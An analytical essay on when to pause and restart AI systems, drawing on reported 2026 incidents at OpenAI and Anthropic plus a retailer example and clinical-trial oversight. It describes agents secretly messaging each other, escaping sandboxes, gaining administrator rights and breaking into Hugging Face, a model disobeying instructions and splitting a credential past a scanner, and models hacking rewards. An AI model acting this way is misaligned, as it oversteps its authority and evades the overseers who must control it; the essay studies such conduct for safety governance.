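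In May, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in the package service. They also exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team observed both behaviours late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service.

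The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they had found, and removed the shared credential from new workloads. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the service again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

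The responders had repaired the service as if it were the only faulty component. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the response's leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The rebuild wiped the messages but not what the models had learned. The research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the message board existed, and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. The model was therefore probably a second faulty component, and it returned when the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

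The service also let one model benefit from another's break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator rights. These agents had not taken part in the first attack, so pausing only the model responsible for it would not have stopped them.

This failure shows that a responder who finds one real fault may stop looking too soon. But one case doesn't prove that narrow stops usually fail, since nobody publishes a technical report when a narrow stop works and there is no break-in.

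### Clearing OpenAI's research workload by workload

OpenAI's second stop was much wider. On 20 July it halted the evaluation involved, initially blocked all outbound network access from the affected sandbox system, and then removed the package service from that system. It also paused its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said it was accepting slower research while it patched the flaws.

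The company then traced the fault from the sandbox to the models. By 23 July staff had reported that the main research model's whole family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running models derived from it. But on 29 July staff found another version from the same family still in light use. To pause everything that depends on a suspect component, an operator needs an accurate list of those dependents. The retailer should keep such a list up to date, since compiling one during an incident would take too long.

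OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way for research runs to execute code. It then decided case by case which workloads could restart under the new controls and which had to wait for changes. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order makes sense if this work helps to find the fault, but it also means that the new controls are first tested on safety and alignment work.

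OpenAI also paused work on Astra, although its *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. Astra depended on the same research infrastructure, and the model that regained administrator rights on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, although its later training was different. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

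Shared components explain only part of that delay. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. A model with that ability could do more harm in a faulty sandbox, so a smaller chance of a fault was enough to justify a pause. We cannot tell from the dates how long OpenAI would have waited if the model had been less capable.

OpenAI's public products stayed available throughout, although GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in. Unlike the public products, the evaluations ran without safeguards that public users' requests pass through. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that sharing a model did not by itself make the public service as dangerous as the evaluations.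 However, OpenAI did not have this result on 20 July, and a large reduction still leaves some risk.

### One training run and an 11-day halt

The September pause began with the single training run that OpenAI's staff had been slow to stop. On 20 September, the model being trained got limited internet access through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation across its most capable models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the halt lasted 11 days. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, which is consistent with an 11-day halt if it began on 20 September.

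Querying a chatbot did little harm compared with breaking into another company. The case for a wide halt was that many runs rely on network isolation, so a gap one model found might also be open to others. OpenAI limited the halt to its most capable models, which makes sense if they were the most likely to find such a gap and the most dangerous once outside.

The July incident also made the wide halt easier to justify, because staff had recently seen a repaired sandbox fail within days and had less reason to believe that the filter was the only weak point. When training resumed, the models no longer had any connection to the internet. OpenAI would not have needed to change this shared arrangement if the fault had belonged to one run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the change into a general policy of training frontier models without live internet access, with separate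 barriers around the sandbox, the computer and the whole cluster.

It is harder to judge whether the halt needed to last 11 days. If staff could have shown in two days that only a few sandboxes had the faulty filter, the other runs could have restarted then. But an operator that has just found a second unexpected route to the internet may reasonably want to search for a third before restarting anything.

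### Anthropic's selective pause

Anthropic paused less of its work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in another company's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic had therefore already identified one faulty component, which was outside the company.

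Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three pauses of different scope. The company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks, it also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which contain the tasks and rewards from which a model learns, that it was using to train unreleased models. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

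Anthropic paused its own evaluations even though the open connection was in someone else's system, and it used the time to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Among those run inside its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that nobody had reported. Models had exploited them, but without compromising any outside system.

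By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for a new version of the classifier that watches for attempts to escape. Anthropic cleared each environment separately, so it could restart most of the work without waiting for these.

However, Anthropic also suspected a fault in the models themselves. It believed that they had explained away signs that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Such a fault would be present in every environment, so closing the open connection removed only one opportunity for harm. The selective pause therefore depended on the new monitoring to catch further harmful behavior.

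Anthropic had earlier evidence that a faulty training environment can leave a fault in the model. In February 2026, it noticed that a model in training was learning to exploit its rewards. It rolled the model back three days and changed the environments, because repairing the environments alone would have left the learned behavior in place. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to escape its sandbox and attack other systems more than the model from before this training did. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it shows that the fault can spread this way but not how often it does in ordinary training.

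Faults in the code around the environments had also caused problems in the spring. Anthropic discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking, and traced this to several misconfigurations. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying system. Replacing flawed environments one at a time would not have corrected the code they shared. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them.

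Both companies have since reduced how much their systems share. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment, and Anthropic retired some of its own. The retailer could likewise give the support assistant its own retrieval index and servers, so that a wrong answer about a heater would no longer be a reason to suspect the gift adviser or the review summariser. But it would then have more indexes to update when a product is recalled, and missing one could lead to another wrong answer.

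## What repair and retesting justify a restart

In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed. Those failures proved little about whether the service blocked outside access. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of succeeding, all three would fail 5% of the time, and agents looking for a way out can try far more often than that. An operator is less likely to restart on so little evidence if it has written restart criteria, the conditions it must show are met before a paused system may run again.

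### From the cause to a new baseline

Suppose the retailer has paused its assistant for sending a customer's address to a stranger. The tool log shows that the assistant looked up the account by name alone, and that two customers had the same name. Engineers change the account tool so that it refuses any lookup without an order number. A sound restart then depends on seven pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | At the retailer | What can go wrong without it |
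|---|---|---|
| Cause found | The log shows a lookup by name alone | Staff repair something harmless, and a quiet week looks like success |
| Repair made | Every server runs the new account tool | One server still has the old tool |
| Original failure no longer reproduced | The recorded conversation no longer causes a leak | The repair misses the very case that led to the pause |
| Fresh cases passed | Staff try mistyped order numbers and couples who share an email address | The repair works only for the recorded conversation |
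| No new faults | The assistant still handles refunds and returns correctly | Customers who have lost their order number can't get help |
| Limited return under closer watch | 5% of customers get the assistant, and software searches every conversation for leaks | A fault that tests missed reaches all customers at once |
| New baseline | Reviewers audit the repaired version for two weeks | Staff compare later readings with a version no longer in use |

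A clean replay of the original conversation is evidence that the repair worked only if the old version still repeats the leak in some replays. Language models vary their answers, so the unrepaired assistant might repeat the leak in only one replay out of five. Five clean replays in a row would then occur 33% of the time even if the repair had done nothing, and staff would need 14 clean replays in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

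The amount of testing needed also depends on the kind of repair. The account tool is ordinary software, so engineers can read the code and confirm with a few dozen cases that it refuses lookups without an order number. If the retailer had only told the assistant in its system prompt to be careful with names, engineers would have to test many conversations to learn how often the assistant followed the instruction.

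A repair that involves retraining can change behaviour well beyond the original fault. Even an ordinary new version can get worse in some respects, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and would press ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. A retest that covered only the previous version's faults could have missed both problems.

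Data from the limited return would make a poor baseline because staff are watching more closely than usual and may catch errors that routine audits miss. The retailer should use the old baseline until it has had two ordinary weeks of full service. It should also keep its 2% limit. If the repaired assistant has an error rate of 1.4%, someone should decide whether that is acceptable before it becomes the new baseline.

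### How many clean sessions are enough

Suppose an update introduced the leak, which appears in one session in 1,000. If the repair doesn't work, staff still have a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no leak in 500 sessions. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 clean sessions to bring this chance down to 5%, and they need about 4,600 to bring it down to 1%.

The 3,000 sessions have to be different conversations. Repeating 30 recorded conversations 100 times each would give the same total but show almost nothing about customers whose problems differ from those in the recordings.

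Knowing the cause can greatly reduce the number of clean test sessions needed. If one in 1,000 sessions leaks an address, and leaks happen only when two customers have the same name, which is true in 2% of sessions, then one in 20 of those shared-name sessions leaks. Staff could test only shared-name sessions, and 59 clean ones would be as convincing as 3,000 chosen at random. If staff are wrong about the cause, however, all 59 could be clean while the fault continues in sessions they didn't test.

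The retailer can run its first 3,000 sessions with invented customers, so that any remaining fault exposes no real addresses. It still needs to return the assistant to a small share of real customers, because they write in ways that testers don't expect. At 5% of customers, the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, so reaching 3,000 takes three days. If the leak-detection software finds only 80% of leaks, the retailer needs about 3,750 conversations, which take nearly four days.

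The limited return also reduces the harm if the repair has failed. If the search runs once a day, a full return would leak about 20 addresses before anyone knew, while a return for 5% of customers would leak about one.

A strict test will sometimes reject a useful repair. If a repair cuts the leak rate from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 10,000, a test of 3,000 sessions will still find at least one leak about 26% of the time. The retailer should accept that risk for leaked addresses, since any leak means the fault is still there. No repair will eliminate wrong answers about refunds, so the criterion for those has to allow some errors and should specify how many in advance.

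### Testing again after a failure

Teams usually retest a repair after it fails. If a bad repair passes a test 10% of the time, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five tries.

A pass is much weaker evidence that a fix works if staff retest the same fix until it passes than if they write a new one after each failure. Suppose half of all fixes are good, and a good fix passes 90% of the time while a bad one passes 10% of the time. A fix that passes its only test then has a 90% chance of being good. If staff test each new fix once on fresh cases, this is true even of a fifth fix that passes after four others failed, provided that later fixes are as likely to be good as earlier ones. But if they test the same fix up to five times and accept it on the first pass, an accepted fix has only a 71% chance of being good. Reusing the same test cases for each new fix also weakens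 the evidence, because engineers learn which cases failed and may repair only those.

The retailer can safely allow five tries if each one is stricter. A test that requires 2,300 clean sessions would wrongly pass a system with a leak rate of one in 1,000 about 10% of the time. If the retailer requires 3,900 clean sessions, that chance falls to 2% per try, and the chance of at least one wrong pass in five tries stays just below 10%.

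If nobody knows how many tries a repair will take, the retailer can halve the allowed chance of error each time. The first try gets 5%, the second 2.5%, the third 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 10%. The first test then needs about 3,000 clean sessions, and each later test needs about 700 more than the one before. This works only if staff record every attempt, including any they abandoned because a test account "looked wrong".

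### The restart of OpenAI's long-horizon model

One of the few restarts that a developer has described in any detail involved an internal OpenAI model built for long tasks, not a public product. During limited use by employees, the model showed a persistence that earlier models had lacked. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could. In another case, it split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a scanner.

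OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, which likely contributed to the failures. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is some evidence that the evaluations measured the right thing.

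OpenAI tested the new monitoring by returning the model to a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This covers much of the chain, but the replay is hard to assess because OpenAI does not say how many environments it used. Even if the model had attempted 20 serious actions and the monitor had caught them all, the monitor could still be missing up to 14% of such actions. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model did not necessarily repeat the original misbehaviour, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay cannot test whether the monitor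 would have caught the misbehaviour.

The severity judgement is also open to question. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out before it ran. In another missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter those of other employees. An operator that counts unauthorised access as a trigger event would probably not call this minor. OpenAI published neither a severity scale nor a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether these misses would have failed a standard set before the replay.

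The weeks of use after the restart are probably better evidence than the replay, since they involved new tasks. However, the monitor was one of the main ways to notice a serious action, so any that it missed might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less, and each adjustment makes the earlier test slightly less relevant. The retailer could keep its incident replays and run them after every such change.

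### Replays and honeypots after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident used recorded activity instead of letting the agents act again. This makes it a cleaner test of the monitor, because the misbehaviour happens in every replay. But it can't show how the agents would respond to an intervention. If a monitor had stopped some of them in July, the others might have looked for a way around it, as the long-horizon model did with the scanner.

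The alert in the replay came early enough that even a response as slow as September's would have been in time. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the reconstruction, and the company acknowledges that its misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. A successful replay therefore supports a restart only if the operator has also confirmed that the monitor now covers everywhere the system runs.

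A replay should also include ordinary activity. A monitor that flags everything would catch every recorded attack, so the operator needs to know how many alerts it raises on a normal day.

OpenAI also wrote a test based on the incident to see whether newer models had the same tendency. The test used the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity evaluation and added "honeypots", targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to access them in 56% of tests. Astra never tried to, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not passed just by giving up.

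Sol's 56% matters as much as Astra's zero because it shows that the test can reproduce the failure. If Astra had the same tendency as Sol, the chance of seeing no attempts in even five tests would be less than 2%, so the difference between the models is almost certainly real under these conditions. But the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, and even 100 without an attempt would be consistent with an attempt rate of about 3%. Astra may also have recognised the honeypots as a test. A clean result for one version also does not carry over to the next; the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority.

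### Searching for new routes before resuming training

Before it restarted frontier training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. This was a much harder test than repeating the September escape. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

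OpenAI said in a statement carried by The Tribune that none of the escape routes it had found was both easy to use and invisible to its monitors. Routes that are hard to use, or easy to use but detectable, could therefore remain. The easy, detectable routes are tolerable only if someone acts on the alert in time, and the failure to do so was the problem in September.

When a search finds this many flaws, the operator can roughly estimate how many remain by having two teams search separately. If each team finds ten flaws and five of them are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two teams have found 15, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely if both consist of agents running the same model.

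Outside testers can help with this if they also check the repairs. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several flaws. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

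As part of its August restart, OpenAI had also done smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest planned run was on hold, to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. A small run costs less to stop and does less harm if the fault is still there. But some faults may appear only after much longer training, so the run still needs close monitoring as it grows.

### Waymo's school bus repair

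A software recall by the robotaxi company Waymo shows how a repair can fail in use. In the autumn of 2025, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past buses that had stopped for children. The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 cases by 20 November, about 13 weeks into the school year. It said five of them happened that month, after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving, but the company declined.

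In December, Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, covering just over 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update that Waymo had already installed by 17 November. But the district reported further cases after that date, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

Nineteen cases in 13 weeks is about 1.5 a week. If the repair had done nothing, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two school weeks without a case, so Waymo could have learned fairly quickly whether it had worked. Christmas holiday weeks would not count, because school buses aren't running. The later cases show that the repair was incomplete, but judging whether it helped at all would require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus before and after the update.

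The district's request would have given Waymo a narrow pause and a natural restart criterion. Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at the busiest hours while it tested the software on closed roads with real buses, then sent them back once the software passed. Waymo instead left the cars in service and found out on public roads whether the repair worked.

### Agreeing on the retest in advance

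Medical device makers can settle the terms of a retest before they need one. In 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can later make the changes the plan describes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, completed in December 2024, asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the data, the performance measures and the results that the new version must achieve. For software that detects brain bleeds, the plan might allow retraining on scans from new machines if the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a separate set of scans. If it finds only 93%, the manufacturer cannot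 release it under the plan.

Such a plan sets the pass mark before anyone has worked for weeks on a particular version. It can specify the retest even for a fault nobody has foreseen, though it cannot describe the repair. The retailer could decide today that after any leak of personal data, the assistant must complete 3,000 varied test sessions without a leak and then serve 5% of customers for three days. Engineers would later add tests for the specific cause, and they could make the retest harder but not easier.

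### Whether the bar for restarting should be higher

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers pause certain work when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Under their scheme, the safety standard for resuming is higher than the one that triggers the pause.

This is not obviously right if the aim is to minimize expected harm. The retailer should run the assistant whenever it expects running to cause less harm than pausing. If there is one leak in 1,000 sessions and a leaked address is as bad as 100 wrong answers, the expected harms are equal when the chance of a fault is 5%. That threshold is the same whether the assistant is currently running or paused.

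The retailer nevertheless needs more evidence to restart, because the confirmed leak makes a fault more likely before retesting begins. Suppose staff are 80% confident in their repair, which leaves a 20% chance that the fault is still there. They need about 1,560 clean sessions to bring this down to 5%. If they are 50% confident, they need about 2,940.

A better reason for a higher bar for restarting is that each pause cuts off conversations and leaves refunds half finished. Suppose the retailer stops the assistant on any day with 13 or more serious errors in 500 conversations, and restarts it as soon as the error rate falls to 1.9%, just under the 2% limit. Even if the rate stayed there, random variation alone would trigger another stop within a week about 70% of the time. If the retailer waited until the rate fell to 1.2%, that chance would be about 6%.

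But strict requirements for restarting also make staff less willing to pause. An engineer who knows that a pause will last at least a week may wait for more evidence before ordering one, while the fault does more harm. The retailer can reduce this problem by treating false alarms separately. If staff can show that a suspected leak was a colleague using a test account, they should restart the assistant at once, without 3,000 test sessions. The stricter requirements should apply only when staff have confirmed a fault or cannot explain the event.

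Outsiders can check whether a system meets the operator's standard for restarting only if the operator publishes that standard. Critics complained in 2026 that AI developers describe in detail which capabilities would force them to act, but give no numbers for the safeguards that would let them resume. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized" but gives no figure. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed Astra's release.

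Developers can state how many cases they will test and how many serious misses they will accept, even though they have some reasons not to publish a single number. Faults differ, a fixed target encourages people to optimise for the test, and details of a safeguard could help attackers.

OpenAI's chief executive and president later suggested that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours measuring that level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal is only a partial answer because it leaves open how to enforce the limits and again bases the numerical threshold on capability. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories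 and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

OpenAI has begun to require safety cases for research it wants to start or continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued for extending them to AI, on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

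In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating. They should also attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block the run if the rate crosses a threshold, which would make honeypot results easier to trust. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement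 learning, so they do not set conditions for returning a public product to service.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. It also recommends that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without such a record, a company could repair and restart the model while a second model continued to learn from the first one's faulty grades.

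The retailer could turn its chain of evidence into a safety case with little extra work. The main claim would be that the assistant no longer sends one customer's address to another. To support that claim, staff would list the cause, the changed account tool, the retest results and the assumptions behind them. One is that customers don't know each other's order numbers. If the retailer started printing order numbers on the outside of its parcels, that assumption would no longer hold, and staff would have to reconsider the restart even though nobody had changed the assistant.

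## Who decides, and how far a rule fixed in advance should bind

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines would let any of several senior managers veto a training run, but those managers all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The retailer has a similar problem, because the manager who would have to pause the assistant also pays for the phone agents who replace it.

### The argument for committing in advance

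Many people conclude that an operator should tie its own hands. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The people who run a system bear much of the cost of stopping it.
2. When they have to decide, the evidence is usually ambiguous.
3. People tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour.
4. They will therefore stop too late, unless someone writes the rule before the evidence arrives and someone else applies it.

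The first premise is true of whoever owns the product's budget, but not of everyone in the company. A privacy officer who would take the blame for a leaked address, and doesn't pay for the phone line, has a reason to stop the assistant too readily. Stopping can also cost less than expected. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

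The second premise applies better to error rates than to trigger events. Ten serious errors in a day could be chance variation in a sound assistant or the usual count for one whose error rate has doubled. A log entry showing that the assistant sent an address to the wrong customer needs much less interpretation.

Good experimental evidence supports the third premise. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each guessed what a judge had awarded. When participants knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to agree on a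 settlement, compared with 6% of the others. The participants were bargaining over small sums, so the size of the effect may be different for an engineer with a release to defend.

The experiment also supports writing the rule early, since people judged the file more evenly when they did not yet know which reading would benefit them. But the retailer's manager knows months before any alarm that a limit of 3% would give her fewer pauses than 2%. Someone who is not responsible for her budget should therefore help to set the limit as well as apply it.

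Reviewers can bias the count even when the rule sets a strict number. Suppose the error rate has doubled to 2%, and reviewers who want to avoid a pause excuse one serious error in five as a misunderstanding. They then record about eight errors a day instead of ten, and the chance that the count reaches the daily boundary of ten falls from 54% to about 28%.

### Unforeseen faults, gamed measures and rivals

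A stopping rule can only cover problems that the people who wrote it thought of. Nobody had written a sycophancy limit for GPT-4o, so a company that stopped only when a written rule required it would have kept the update in service. This is a good objection to treating the rule as a complete list of reasons to stop, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rule when a listed event happens.

People can also satisfy a rule without making the system safer. If the retailer judges the assistant's team by the serious error rate, the team could have the assistant pass every difficult question to the phone line. The error rate would fall, but customers with difficult problems would wait longer. The retailer could catch this by also tracking how many conversations the assistant passes on. Written reports have the same weakness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory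 risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

The third objection is that stopping achieves little if competitors carry on. It has little force for the retailer, because a rival's faulty assistant does not make the retailer's own any safer. It matters more to companies that develop the most capable models and believe they are more careful than their rivals. Under the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter called RogerDearnaley illustrates the point with rough figures. If things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does, then stopping alone would be a bad bet.

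The calculation assumes that a pause has no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that a pause by Anthropic could persuade its rivals to slow down too, and that this would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Pausing would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of persuading them. Nobody has measured that probability, and companies have an interest in believing it is low.

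### A default that someone can override

A reasonable middle position is to make the pause automatic but allow an override. When the error count crosses the boundary, the assistant stops unless a named person outside the product team signs an override. That person records why they think the alarm is false, what evidence would change their mind, and when the override expires. After a trigger event such as a leaked address, they can restart the assistant only once staff have shown that the report was wrong or fixed the fault.

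Staff may also pause the assistant before the count reaches any boundary, so that they can respond to faults nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Pausing should require less justification than an override, which leaves customers exposed if it is mistaken, because a mistaken pause ends as soon as someone notices the mistake.

Allowing overrides lets the manager's bias affect the decision again, but a record of the overrides can reveal that bias. Suppose the retailer has ten alarms over five years. Its chart averages one false alarm a year, and the assistant has about one real fault a year, so about five of the ten alarms should be real. If managers overrode nine of them, they probably kept the assistant running through at least four real faults.

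### How clinical trials divide the decision

For decades, medical researchers have used a similar arrangement called a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who review a trial's results while it is still running. It usually includes doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or someone who speaks for patients. In 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration advised sponsors to avoid appointing anyone with a serious financial or scientific stake in the result. A charter sets out when the committee will meet, which stopping boundaries it will use and who may see which data.

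Most committees meet in two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment and data quality. In the closed session, only the committee and the statistician who prepared its report see the results for each treatment group, including deaths and side effects. The sponsor and the trial's doctors normally do not see these results until the trial ends, so they cannot react to an early trend the way the doctors in Skovlund's cancer trials did.

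The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why outsiders help. Its investigators tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in patients who had had a heart attack. Many doctors already prescribed such drugs, and the investigators originally designed the trial to test only for a benefit. The outside committee had them add a boundary for harm. In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, after 56 of the 730 patients who took them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo.

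A committee treats its boundaries as guides because each boundary usually concerns one outcome, while patients care about several. It might continue past a boundary if the death records from one hospital were incomplete, or stop before reaching one if another trial had just settled the question. In the Women's Health Initiative's trial of oestrogen, which enrolled 10,739 women, the results had not crossed any boundary by the end of 2003, and the committee disagreed about whether to continue. The US National Institutes of Health, which sponsored the trial, stopped the treatment about a year early because oestrogen had raised the risk of stroke and did not appear to prevent heart disease, the main outcome the trial was testing.

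That case also shows that the committee's power is limited, because it normally makes a recommendation and the sponsor decides. A sponsor that rejects a recommendation to stop must be ready to explain its decision to regulators and ethics boards, so it rarely does this without careful thought.

The retailer could appoint a committee of three people from outside the product team, including a statistician, and show them the full error counts. A committee like this couldn't handle emergencies, because trial committees often meet only every few months and someone must respond within minutes when an assistant is leaking information. It could approve the boundaries, review each override and decide on restarts, while the night shift applied the list of trigger events.

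### OpenAI's committees and Anthropic's changed pledge

OpenAI divides these decisions among three bodies. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation that leadership accepts or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

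The advisory group understands the models better than outsiders would, but its members have a stake in the company's success. The board committee is closer to a trial's monitoring committee, but it depends largely on what management tells it, whereas a monitoring committee gets its results from a statistician who works separately from the sponsor.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is an override with recorded reasons, but OpenAI both benefits from it and judges whether the conditions are met.

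In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if a model's dangerous capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The company revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead.

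The change can be defended as honest, since a pledge that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners, and it may apply most of the time. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause when it matters most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That is a kind of stopping rule, but he names no observation that would trigger it. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time.

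### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Amodei published the essay on 30 November 2026. It describes three separate restrictions, with different conditions for lifting them:

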